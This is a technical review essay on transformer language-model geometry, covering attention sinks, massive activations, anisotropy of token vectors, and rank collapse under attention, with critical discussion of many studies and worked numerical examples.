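An attention block consists of several heads, each of which uses linear maps to turn the normalised copy of every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. The full weight therefore has to be distributed among the available tokens, even if no earlier token is relevant.

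In the middle layers, much of the attention weight goes to a token that carries little meaning, called an attention sink. A massive activation makes a token's key almost constant, so a head can learn queries that match that key in any prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, attention scores tend to be negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. If the sink had a score of 1 and each of 100 other tokens had a score of −5, the sink would get 80% of the weight.

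Researchers explain what the model gains from the sink in two ways. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, following Bondarenko and colleagues, argue that attending to the sink nearly switches a head off, because a sink whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the sink's contribution as a bias, because in LLaMA2-7B the sink contributes almost the same vector to every token that attends to it. The two accounts differ mainly in how large this vector is. The zeroing test can't distinguish between them, because it changes the sink's key as well as its value. Performance may collapse because the model loses a constant it relies on, or because the attention that went to the sink now brings in unwanted content from other tokens.

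Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also cite an argument by Barbero and colleagues that sinks limit mixing between tokens. If 90% of a head's weight goes to the sink, only 10% is left to blend other tokens, which helps to keep their states distinct. The spread of attention weights drops sharply in most models after the first few layers, though a head that attends only to the previous word would also have a low spread. Sink strength also depends on the prompt, mostly in the middle and late layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks bias some heads towards nearby words. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds sinks in certain models that differ fundamentally from the one on the opening token.

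### Do sinks need massive activations?

In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first-layer MLP output also eliminated the sinks. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. The link between compression and sinks is weaker in other models. In an earlier version of their paper, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported that in Pythia 410M the compression disappeared but the sinks remained. In the revised version, they remove the MLP output at more of that model's layers and list sinks that survive without compression only as an exception in some models.

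Models trained with a different attention block give clearer evidence. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each head's output by gates between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. With its gates near 0, a head can contribute almost nothing without putting its attention weight on a sink. In the most effective version, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and massive activations also shrank. Gating the values instead of the head's output reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place, so sinks don't require massive activations.

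Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach the same conclusion by changing the normalisation, which suppressed massive activations but preserved the sinks. They found that either can be suppressed separately without making the model worse at predicting text. They think the two occur together because of how standard transformers are built, particularly the practice of normalising only the copy that enters each block. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks and compression as two sides of the same coin, which fits LLaMA3 8B well but does not hold for transformers in general.

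This also changes what we can conclude from the zeroing test. A trained model can break without its massive activations even if the same architecture could have learned to do without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already shown this with a small GPT-2 model. With one learned key and value added to each head, it performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. The gpt-oss models have a learned score that takes up attention but no learned value, and they still have massive activations and first-token sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that these models still need the first token to supply a constant.

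Shi and colleagues found similar evidence in Qwen3-4B. They masked (set to zero) part of the first token's input to attention in every layer after the massive activation appears. Without masking, the fine-tuned model averaged 64.4% on five benchmarks. Masking the 10% of coordinates with the largest normalisation factors raised this to 64.9%, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%. But when they fine-tuned the model with all coordinates masked from the start, it reached 62.2%. Most of the drop therefore came from removing something the model had learned to rely on.

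If the long first row causes the compression, models without it should lack the dominant direction. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that the first token comes to dominate the representation during training in ordinary models, but much less so in models with gated attention.

### Does compression explain good mid-layer embeddings?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on these results with a broader theory they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the matrix and attention sinks restrict mixing. In the last 15%, the vectors' lengths become similar again, and attention concentrates on particular positions, such as the previous token.

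Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect these phases to what each layer's states are useful for. When they read next-token predictions directly from intermediate layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays mostly flat until 40 to 60% of the depth in the larger models, then rises sharply. Embedding tasks use a state as a summary of a text for purposes such as search or classification. Across 32 of these tasks, performance is instead best at 25 to 75% of the depth, where it is 10 to 20% better than in early or late layers. They argue that compression helps with embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant information and concentrating useful features in a few dimensions.

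The theorem doesn't support this last step. It shows that one long row can dominate a spectrum, but lengthening that row removes nothing from the others. If the embedding is the last token's state, it doesn't include the massive first row. If it is the average over all tokens, the first token adds almost the same vector to every text's embedding. In the example with lengths of 100 and 1, the averages for two texts with unrelated content would have a cosine similarity of 0.99. This shared vector would make a search based on cosine similarity worse, and it wouldn't help a linear classifier, which can cancel it with a constant term.

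The timing is also weak evidence. The compressed phase covers about two thirds of the network, so almost anything that peaks in the middle will coincide with it. In LLaMA3 8B, compression starts in the first layer, well before the layers with the best embeddings. Cheng and colleagues also found that the last tokens of different prompts vary in more dimensions in the middle layers, whereas the explanation requires them to vary in fewer.

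*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that effective rank in Evo, a model trained on DNA, peaks at layers 9 and 10, and that the first-token spike and the compression both appear at layer 11. The paper recommends taking embeddings from layer 10, just before the compression, partly for numerical stability. These results come from only one model.

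Massive activations could still help embeddings indirectly. If sinks stop tokens from blending together, the content tokens may keep more distinct information, but that benefit would come from restricted attention, not from a low-dimensional matrix. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' ablations measured entropy, sinks and vector lengths, but not the effect on embeddings. A direct test would compare embeddings layer by layer in two models trained the same way, one with gated attention and one without. If the gated model's best embeddings also came from its middle layers, compression by the first token could not explain their quality.

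## Why do the other tokens also share a common direction?

Leaving out the first token removes the longest row of the within-prompt matrix, but the remaining tokens' vectors can still point in similar directions. Researchers found this well before they described massive activations because they were comparing the angles between vectors, not their lengths.

### Random words with similar vectors

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences through GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent model, and computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer (12).

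The average cosine also sets a minimum for the top share. If all the vectors are rescaled to length 1 and $m$ is their mean, then in a large sample the average cosine between pairs is $\|m\|^2$. The average squared projection onto the direction of $m$ is at least the square of the average projection, which is also $\|m\|^2$. The uncentred top share of the rescaled vectors is therefore at least 60% in GPT-2's middle layers.

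First tokens alone can't produce the high average cosine similarity between sampled words. If one sampled word in ten came first in its sentence, and all first words pointed the same way while the rest pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine would be only $0.1^2$, or 0.01.

First tokens may have distorted another of Ethayarajh's results, though. In GPT-2, the average cosine between a word and the mean vector of its sentence was about the same as between two random words, and Ethayarajh concluded that words in the same sentence are no more alike than random words. But a vector normally has a higher cosine with a mean that includes it than with another single vector. For example, ten equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.6 each have a cosine of 0.8 with their mean. A very long first-token vector that dominated the sentence mean could explain why the cosine in GPT-2 wasn't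 higher, and Ethayarajh doesn't mention excluding first tokens.

### An offset, a large coordinate, or clusters

Several arrangements of vectors can concentrate their squared magnitude in one direction. Suppose token vectors have 100 coordinates that vary independently around zero with variance 1. We can then change them in one of these ways:

- **Shared offset:** every vector gets the same extra component, 30 units long.
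- **Large coordinate:** one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 instead of 1, still with a mean of zero.
- **Two clusters:** half of the vectors get an extra component of length 30 in one direction, and the other half get one in a perpendicular direction.

| | Mean cosine, uncentred | Top share, uncentred | Top share, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offset | 0.90 | 90% | 1% |
| Large coordinate | 0 | 90% | 90% |
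| Two clusters | 0.45 | 45% | 82% |

Centring removes the offset but leaves the large coordinate unchanged. With two clusters, centring makes one direction *more* dominant, because the overall mean lies halfway between the clusters and most of the remaining variance is along the line joining them. Subtracting each cluster's own mean instead reduces the top direction's share of the variance to 1%.

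After centring, the mean cosine is about 0 in all three cases. *IsoScore* (2021) warns that zero-mean data always look perfectly isotropic by this measure, however unevenly they spread. Even before centring, the mean cosine does not reflect the large coordinate, because pairs in which it has the same sign cancel pairs in which it has opposite signs. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few coordinates dominate the mean cosine. Those coordinates must therefore have means far from zero, and they may also have a large variance.

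Cai and colleagues (2021) showed that the representation space breaks up into clusters and manifolds that are locally more isotropic, which complicates the picture of a single narrow cone, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result more cautiously, as isotropy only within small clusters or low-dimensional manifolds. Part of what looks like one shared direction may therefore be the distance between groups of tokens, which an explanation of the mean offset would not account for.

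### How the loss pushes rare tokens

The oldest explanation concerns the output vectors, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that almost all pairs of these vectors in a translation transformer had positive cosine similarity. The model also used these vectors as its input token embeddings, a common practice called weight tying.

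Let $h$ be the last hidden state at some position, $w_l$ the output vector of token $l$, and $p_l$ the probability the model gives that token. Training minimises $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the actual next token. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_y}=(p_y-1)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_l}=p_l\,h \quad (l\neq y).$$

Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards $h$ and every other token's vector moves away from it. A frequent token's vector moves towards $h$ many times, in many contexts, while almost all of a rare token's updates move its vector away from $h$.

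Suppose the hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, and a rare token has probability $p$ at both. The two pushes on its vector are $(-p,-p)$ and $(-p,p)$, which add up to $(-2p,0)$. The second components cancel, leaving a push opposite to the mean hidden state, (1, 0). Every rare token gets a push in this direction, so their vectors end up together.

Gao and colleagues give a proof for the extreme case, a token that never occurs in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the token's vector moves further in that direction, so without regularisation the vector grows indefinitely. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them all) doesn't contain the origin. They also show that the best vector for a rare token is close to the one for an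 absent token, provided the loss on the text without the rare token is strongly convex.

So the argument needs the hidden states to lie on one side of the origin already. Gao and colleagues derive this from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, rescales them, multiplies each by a learned factor $g_j$ and adds a learned constant $b_j$. The rescaled coordinates add up to zero, so for every hidden state

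$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j}=\sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}.$$

Unless the right-hand side is zero, all the hidden states lie in one plane that doesn't pass through the origin. RMS normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds constants, so the proof doesn't cover models that use it. Their hidden states may still lie on one side of the origin for other reasons.

### Freezing the rare tokens

The push on rare tokens has good experimental support. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, trained a six-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and froze the vectors of the rarest 20% of tokens at their random starting values. They measured isotropy by computing $Z(a)=\sum_i \exp(w_i\cdot a)$ for each principal direction $a$ of the embedding matrix and dividing the smallest value by the largest. A result of 1 means no direction is preferred.

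Freezing the rare tokens' vectors raised this isotropy score from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary, and from 0.426 to 0.840 for frequent tokens, whose vectors were still being trained. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare tokens partway through training, the rare tokens' isotropy fell steeply, and then the frequent tokens' isotropy fell too. Freezing hardly changed overall perplexity, but it raised perplexity on rare tokens from 814 to 3,018 because the model could no longer learn their vectors.

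To find which part of the gradient was responsible, they split it into three: the pull from positions where the token is correct, the push from positions where the correct token is not rare, and the push from positions where it is another rare token. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens' positions raised isotropy slightly, to 0.317. The push from non-rare positions was the main cause. A method that mostly weakens this push raised isotropy from 0.377 to 0.813 in a longer-trained model and cut rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

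Gao and colleagues had instead added a penalty on the cosines between output vectors. It spread the vectors out and slightly improved translation, but it reduces the clustering directly, whatever the cause, so its success is little evidence of what the cause is. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty can't always prevent the clustering.

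### From output vectors to hidden states

Yu and colleagues measured token vectors, not hidden states. Could the same loss give the hidden states a common direction too? It also pushes on $h$, by

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=w_y-\sum_l p_l\,w_l .$$

At the start of training, the model gives each of the $V$ tokens a probability of about $1/V$. If token $l$ makes up a fraction $f_l$ of the text, the average push is $\sum_l (f_l-1/V)\,w_l$. It points towards the vectors of frequent tokens and away from those of rare ones, and it doesn't depend on the context.

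A shared offset $m$ in the last hidden states would add the same amount, $m\cdot w_l$, to token $l$'s score in every context. A model without a separate learned constant for each token could use this to represent how common each token is. A token 1,000 times as frequent as another needs a score about 6.9 higher if the context favours neither. This explanation is consistent with the very high cosines in GPT-2's last layer, but it doesn't require them. If the hidden states or output vectors are long, an offset that is small relative to their length is enough to produce such score differences.

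Kulkarni and colleagues found that the two sets of vectors can behave differently. They trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and computed the effective rank of each unembedding matrix from unsquared singular values. Smaller batches and weaker weight decay both lowered the effective rank. Because these were controlled changes to training, they show that both settings affect the matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and push many output vectors in similar directions, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

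Models trained on more text also had a higher effective rank. However, Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same, so more text also meant larger batches, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The last-token states at the final layer had a higher effective rank than the unembedding matrix, varied less between models, and had low cosine similarity. Differences between unembedding matrices mostly didn't carry over to the states. There is therefore good evidence that the push on rare tokens causes output vectors to cluster, but not that it causes hidden states to share a direction.

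A low effective rank in the unembedding matrix isn't enough to make a model worse, either. Pythia-14M gets worse near the end of training, just as this effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model whose only architectural difference was that it ran the attention and MLP blocks sequentially instead of in parallel, and it showed neither problem. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank but didn't deteriorate.

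### Frequency inside the network

Token frequency also seems to matter in the hidden layers, but the evidence there is correlational. Parupudi credits Puccetti and colleagues (2022) with linking token frequency to outlier dimensions, a handful of coordinates with oversized values. An earlier study by Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing such dimensions damages BERT, which shows that the model uses them but doesn't show that frequency creates them.

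In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that would reinforce an existing imbalance between directions. They assume that a token's vectors lie near a smooth surface. Over a small distance $t$, movement along the surface is proportional to $t$, while the surface bends away from flat by an amount proportional only to $t^2$. The weight gradients have the same imbalance, so the network learns mostly from the directions along the surface and then relies on them more. Frequent tokens should show this most strongly, because their vectors stay within a small region. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens did move less between training checkpoints (correlation about −0.5), but in two EuroBERT models the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

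Bernas and colleagues then took the main directions of variation in early hidden states from ten models and compared the gradients along them with those along perpendicular directions. Early in training, the main directions often had at least ten times as much squared gradient per dimension. But the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products,

$$B=\sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j-\mu)^\top ,$$

where $x_j-\mu$ is the centred hidden state and $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the layer's output. Even if the errors had nothing to do with the states, $B$ would be largest along the directions in which the states vary most. The result is therefore close to what we would expect under almost any account of where those directions came from. Testing the proposed feedback would require changing the gradients during training and checking whether the hidden states become more isotropic.

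### Is anisotropy inherent to attention?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. They found high average cosines in language models that read characters or bytes instead of subword tokens, and even higher ones in those that also predict characters or bytes. These vocabularies are small but don't remove frequency effects completely, because some characters and bytes are much rarer than others.

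Speech models are stronger evidence, since many of them don't predict text. Every layer of every speech model tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Image transformers gave mixed results. BEiT and DeiT had clearly anisotropic layers, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer. Most convolutional image networks were isotropic.

Godey and colleagues looked for a mechanism by adding the same vector $b$ to every input of an untrained BERT block. As $b$ got longer, attention concentrated on fewer tokens. They propose that training favours such sharp attention and so makes the hidden states drift in a common direction.

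The arithmetic shows what kind of sharpness an offset can produce. Ignoring learned constants and the usual scaling, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ combines the query and key maps. With the offset it becomes

$$x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M b + b^\top M x_j + b^\top M b .$$

Softmax compares the scores of different tokens $j$ for the same $i$, so the second and fourth terms cancel out. The only new term that matters is $b^\top M x_j$, which is the same for every $i$, so the offset pushes every token's attention toward the same targets. That would help a head form an attention sink, but it would not help a head that has to attend to different words for different queries.

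This also weakens their evidence from training. In checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key drifted in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention became sharper. The dot product of the two averages adds the same constant to every score, so it can't sharpen attention unless the keys also differ along the direction of the average query.

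The intervention with $b$ shows that an offset can sharpen attention, but the claim is that the need for sharp attention creates the offset. The only evidence for this claim is that the offset and sharp attention develop together during training. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), acknowledges that the untrained block leaves out training dynamics. It suggests redesigning attention so that it can be sharp without changing the geometry of the hidden states, which would be a much better test.

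An attention sink could create an offset if, as in LLaMA2-7B, it adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. How much this raises the average cosine depends on that vector's length relative to the rest of the state.

The word "inherent" is too strong in any case. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied with examples of transformers that lack the anisotropy, and the low cosines that Kulkarni and colleagues report in final layers also suggest that it isn't inherent. Godey and colleagues' own results for MiT are another counterexample. Attention may encourage a common direction, but trained models evidently don't have to have a strong one.

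The training objective seems to matter too, at least for the large-coordinate form of concentration. Parupudi measured the share of variance in the most variable coordinate of 19 text encoders with up to seven billion parameters. Nine encoders exceeded 1%, and nearly all of these were plain language models. Most of the well-spread ones had extra training to give related sentences similar vectors and unrelated ones different vectors. The two exceptions were E5-Mistral, which was concentrated despite this training, and multilingual BERT, which was well spread without it. The encoders also differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the objective.

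## Does attention itself drive tokens toward one direction?

Godey and colleagues traced the shared direction to attention having to be selective. Attention could also cause it more directly, because its outputs are weighted averages. Averages of the same tokens tend to be more alike than the tokens themselves. If nothing counteracted this, a deep enough network would give every token the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

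### Averaging two tokens

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and each gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. If a layer outputs only these averages, then

$$x_1' = 0.75\,x_1+0.25\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.25\,x_1+0.75\,x_2 .$$

The mean of the two vectors stays the same, but their difference halves. After ten such layers, the difference is about a thousandth of its original size.

A real transformer uses a skip connection, which adds the average to the vector already in the residual stream. If the head passes on the tokens' vectors unchanged (an identity value map), their mean doubles and their difference grows by half, so the ratio of difference to mean falls by a quarter per layer. The tokens still become more parallel, but the ratio takes about 16 layers to fall to 1%, compared with 7 without the skip connection.

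If the value map multiplies every vector by $v$, the ratio changes by a factor of $(1+v/2)/(1+v)$ per layer. For $v=-0.2$ this factor is 1.125, so the difference grows relative to the mean, because the head subtracts a larger fraction of the mean than of the difference. A skip connection alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) reports that Dovonon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about transformers, where the outcome depends on the spectrum of the value and output maps.

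### Why collapse can accelerate

The example kept the attention weights fixed, but real attention computes them from the tokens, and similar tokens get similar weights. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0.741 and −0.741, and the score between two tokens is their product. Softmax then gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first layer. Without a skip connection, the weights soon become almost equal, as the table shows.

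| Layer | Weight on itself | Difference left | Difference left with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.568 | 6.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.017% | 12.5% |

Once the difference $r$ is small, the two tokens' weights differ by an amount proportional to $r^2$. The difference between their averages is this amount times $r$, so it is proportional to $r^3$.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound of this kind for networks made only of attention layers. Let $R_\ell$ be what remains of the token matrix after layer $\ell$ when we subtract the single row that best fits all the tokens. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and without skip connections or MLP blocks,

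$$\|R_L\| \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|R_0\|^{\,3^L} ,$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The constant $\beta$ is an upper limit, for every head, on the norm of the matrix that determines its scores times the norm of the matrix that determines its output.

The bound comes from applying $r \to c\,r^3$ repeatedly, with $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. This gives $c\,r^3$, then $c^4r^9$, then $c^{13}r^{27}$. The exponent of $r$ grows exponentially with depth, which is why Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential.

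The bound tends to zero only if $c\,\|R_0\|^2$ is below 1. Larger weights or more widely spread tokens can push this value above 1, and the bound then grows with depth and guarantees nothing. Dong and colleagues still saw collapse well outside the guaranteed range. The proof also assumes that every token can attend to every other, which is not true of GPT-style models.

### Removing skip connections

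Dong and colleagues ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and measured the size of $R_\ell$ relative to the whole token matrix at each layer. Without skip connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. MLP blocks didn't seem to help, but Dong and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because removing the skip connections gives trained MLP blocks inputs unlike those they received in training.

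So they also trained a one-layer transformer to trace two arcs of a circle, a task it can learn without skip connections. When they fed its outputs back in as inputs, the two points drifted together. Adding either a skip connection or an MLP block stopped or drastically slowed the drift.

In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained small image transformers without skip connections. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, fell from 63.7% with two layers to 48.6% with eight and 10%, or chance, with twelve. This drop fits rank collapse, but skip connections also make deep networks easier to train for other reasons.

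The theoretical evidence on skip connections is weaker than the evidence from these experiments. Dong and colleagues proved only that, with skip connections, some choices of weights stop $R_\ell$ from shrinking. Their simplest example sets all value maps to zero, so the attention blocks do nothing. The size of $R_\ell$ can also grow while the tokens become more parallel, as in the two-token example with identity values.

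Skip connections may prevent collapse partly by reducing averaging. A network with skip connections is a sum of paths, each passing through a head in some layers and skipping the others. Dong and colleagues isolated these paths in small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. Paths through a single attention layer had accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on these tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Everett also cites a result by Alman and Song that even if skip connections preserve the rank of the token matrix, a network with small weights is equivalent to a single attention layer.

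### Masks and normalisation

A mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. Under the causal mask of GPT-style models, the first token attends only to itself, and all later tokens can attend to it. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that attention-only networks still collapse under this mask and many others, provided that the weights stay bounded. It is enough that information from some token can reach all the others. After $t$ layers, the distance from complete collapse is at most

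$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{r})^{t/r} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the permitted attention weights, and $r$ is the number of layers that information from the central token needs to reach every other token. This guarantees exponential collapse, not doubly exponential. For the causal mask, $r$ is 1. If each token attends only to itself and its predecessor, $r$ is 99 for a 100-token prompt, so the bound falls far more slowly. In tests on BERT's attention layers, local masks did slow the collapse. In a full transformer, attention sinks can also act as a brake on mixing.

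Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role, because the value matrix could absorb its rescaling. Wu and colleagues point out that the value matrix cannot do this, because normalisation multiplies each token's row by a different number, while the value matrix combines columns in the same way for every token.

They then constructed a case in which normalisation prevents collapse. The value map sends $(a,b)$ to $(a,\,2a+b)$, and the two tokens start at (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.866). The first token attends only to itself, so it stays at (0, 1). The second gives equal weight to both tokens, whose mapped vectors are (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1.866). Their average is (−0.25, −0.433), which is half of the second token's old vector. Normalising it to length 1 restores the old vector, so the two tokens stay 150° apart at any depth. Without normalisation, the second token would gradually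 move to (0, 1).

Whether attention drives tokens toward one direction depends on the value map. Wu and colleagues proved that if every value map is a rotation or reflection, normalised tokens converge exponentially to one point, provided they start out linearly independent and every token can influence every other. This extends an earlier result by Geshkovski and colleagues for identity value maps. Wu and colleagues also proved that the right weights allow stable states of any rank from one to full. In simulations, though, only a small range of starting points led to these states.

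In randomly initialised BERT models, adding normalisation to the attention layers was enough to keep the tokens apart. Skip connections alone made the differences between tokens unstable in deeper layers.

### Gradients and long contexts

Collapse can also prevent a model from learning. Everett credits Noci and colleagues (2022) with showing that if tokens have converged when training starts, the gradients of the query and key maps vanish. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights, so changing the queries or keys has no effect on the output.

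Noci and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each block's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose the two-token example has 100 layers, each with its own random value map that preserves length. In a high-dimensional space, each addition is nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, so squared lengths add. Without the scaling, each layer multiplies the ratio of the tokens' difference to their mean by $\sqrt{1.25/2}$, or about 0.79, so practically nothing is left after 100 layers. The scaling multiplies each addition by 0.1, which leaves 69% of the original ratio. But if all the value maps were the identity, the additions would reinforce one another, and the same scaling would leave only about 1%.

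*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2025) identifies a different kind of collapse, which worsens with context length rather than network depth. The paper attributes it to a gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrix. Each row of this matrix sums to 1, so attention preserves whatever all the tokens share. How well it preserves their differences depends on the other singular values.

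In a simple case, each of the $n$ weights in a row of the attention matrix is $1/n$ plus independent noise of about the same size. The largest singular value is then about 1 and the next about $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000. Even one layer would therefore remove nearly all the differences between tokens in a long context. Nait Saada and colleagues propose removing the outlying largest singular value. However, their analysis concerns random networks, and a trained head that focuses on a few tokens doesn't average over the whole context.

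### Do MLP blocks help?

An MLP block processes each token separately, so it can't separate two identical tokens, but it can enlarge a small difference between tokens. Dong and colleagues allow for this by multiplying $c$ by the largest factor by which an MLP block can stretch any distance. This makes their upper bound looser but doesn't prove that collapse is slower.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that skip connections already prevent collapse and that the model needs MLP blocks only to create new nonlinear features. The paper presents this as a correction to Dong and colleagues, but they had called skip connections crucial and described the effect of MLP blocks as less drastic.

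Cirrincione's main theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It states that adding the attention output raises the rank of almost every token matrix below full rank. "Almost every" allows exceptions with zero total volume, but the matrices below full rank already have zero total volume, so the theorem doesn't rule out any exceptions. Complete collapse, where all the tokens are identical, is one exception. Attention gives identical tokens the same output, so the sum still has rank 1.

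Exact rank counts even the weakest directions, so it can't detect near-collapse. The choice of measure also explains why Cirrincione calls normalisation neutral while Wu and colleagues find that it matters. Rescaling the rows of a matrix doesn't change its rank, but it changes the tokens' relative lengths and therefore the next layer's averages.

MLP blocks can create a common direction without attention. Everett studied untrained networks made only of MLP blocks and used matrices with one row per input. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive in every coordinate. If each block has only one weight matrix, followed by ReLU, every layer adds some of the same all-positive direction to the stream. After 512 layers, this direction accounts for essentially all of the stream's squared magnitude.

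Standard MLP blocks have a second matrix after the activation function, which points each layer's average output in a different random direction. These averages mostly don't reinforce one another, but the top direction's share still reaches 70%. Even so, Everett's effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, stays near 128, half the width.

Everett also measured the effective rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the network's input affect its output. Skip connections help preserve this rank by carrying changes around the blocks. If the network normalises only the copy of the stream that enters each block, the stream grows, so later blocks have less influence and the effective rank levels off. If it normalises the stream itself after each addition, every block keeps the same relative influence and the effective rank falls towards zero with depth.

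Training suffered much more when the Jacobian lost rank than when the representations did. When the Jacobian's effective rank fell to 1 or 2% of the width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped towards chance. But a network with one matrix per block, whose representations had an effective rank of about two before training, matched the two-matrix network's accuracy to within a percentage point. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so this may not hold for language models.

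The papers therefore disagree partly because they measure different things:

| | Dong and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Cirrincione | Everett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Distance from identical tokens | Distance from identical tokens | Exact rank | Effective rank of Jacobian and representations |
| Skip connections | Crucial | Unstable on their own | Sufficient in general | Preserve the Jacobian's rank |
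| MLP blocks | Can slow collapse | Outside the main theorems | Unnecessary against collapse | Reduce the Jacobian's rank and can add a shared direction |
| Normalisation | No role | Can prevent collapse | Leaves rank unchanged | Effect depends on placement |

### Partial clustering in trained models

Complete trained transformers seem to make tokens more alike without making them identical. Wu and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 passages of 128 tokens. The token matrices stayed at full rank, and their smallest singular values remained well above zero, but the average absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth.

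Masumura and Taki found a stronger effect in a GPT-2 Medium model they trained on Wikipedia text. The most common cosine similarity between tokens was about 1 in both the middle and the last layer. They call this partial rank collapse because many tokens, but not all, share a direction. When they changed attention to carry a running average of its scores from layer to layer, the peak at 1 disappeared and perplexity fell from 20.85 to 19.61. The change also altered the balance between attention and the skip connection, so the more varied tokens may not have caused the improvement.

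Geshkovski and colleagues' theory predicts an intermediate stage of this kind, in which tokens quickly form several clusters that merge only slowly. *Part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for these clusters in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT. Its results are exploratory because they rely on a handful of prompts.

The post reports the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In trained models, this share reached 87 to 97% in GPT-2 small but only 1 to 16% in GPT-2 large and XL. In an untrained GPT-2 large, it levelled off at around 75%. In ALBERT base, which applies the same block repeatedly, the share reached 100% by about the third application in the untrained version but was still near zero after the usual twelve in the trained version. The post concludes that the architecture drives tokens together and training resists this.

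First-token vectors can't explain the high shares, because the first token appears in only about 0.4% of the pairs in a 450-token prompt. But they could distort the post's effective ranks, such as 1.6 for GPT-2 small, which come from raw hidden states. A shared offset could also raise all the cosines even without clusters, so the same measurement after centring would be more informative.

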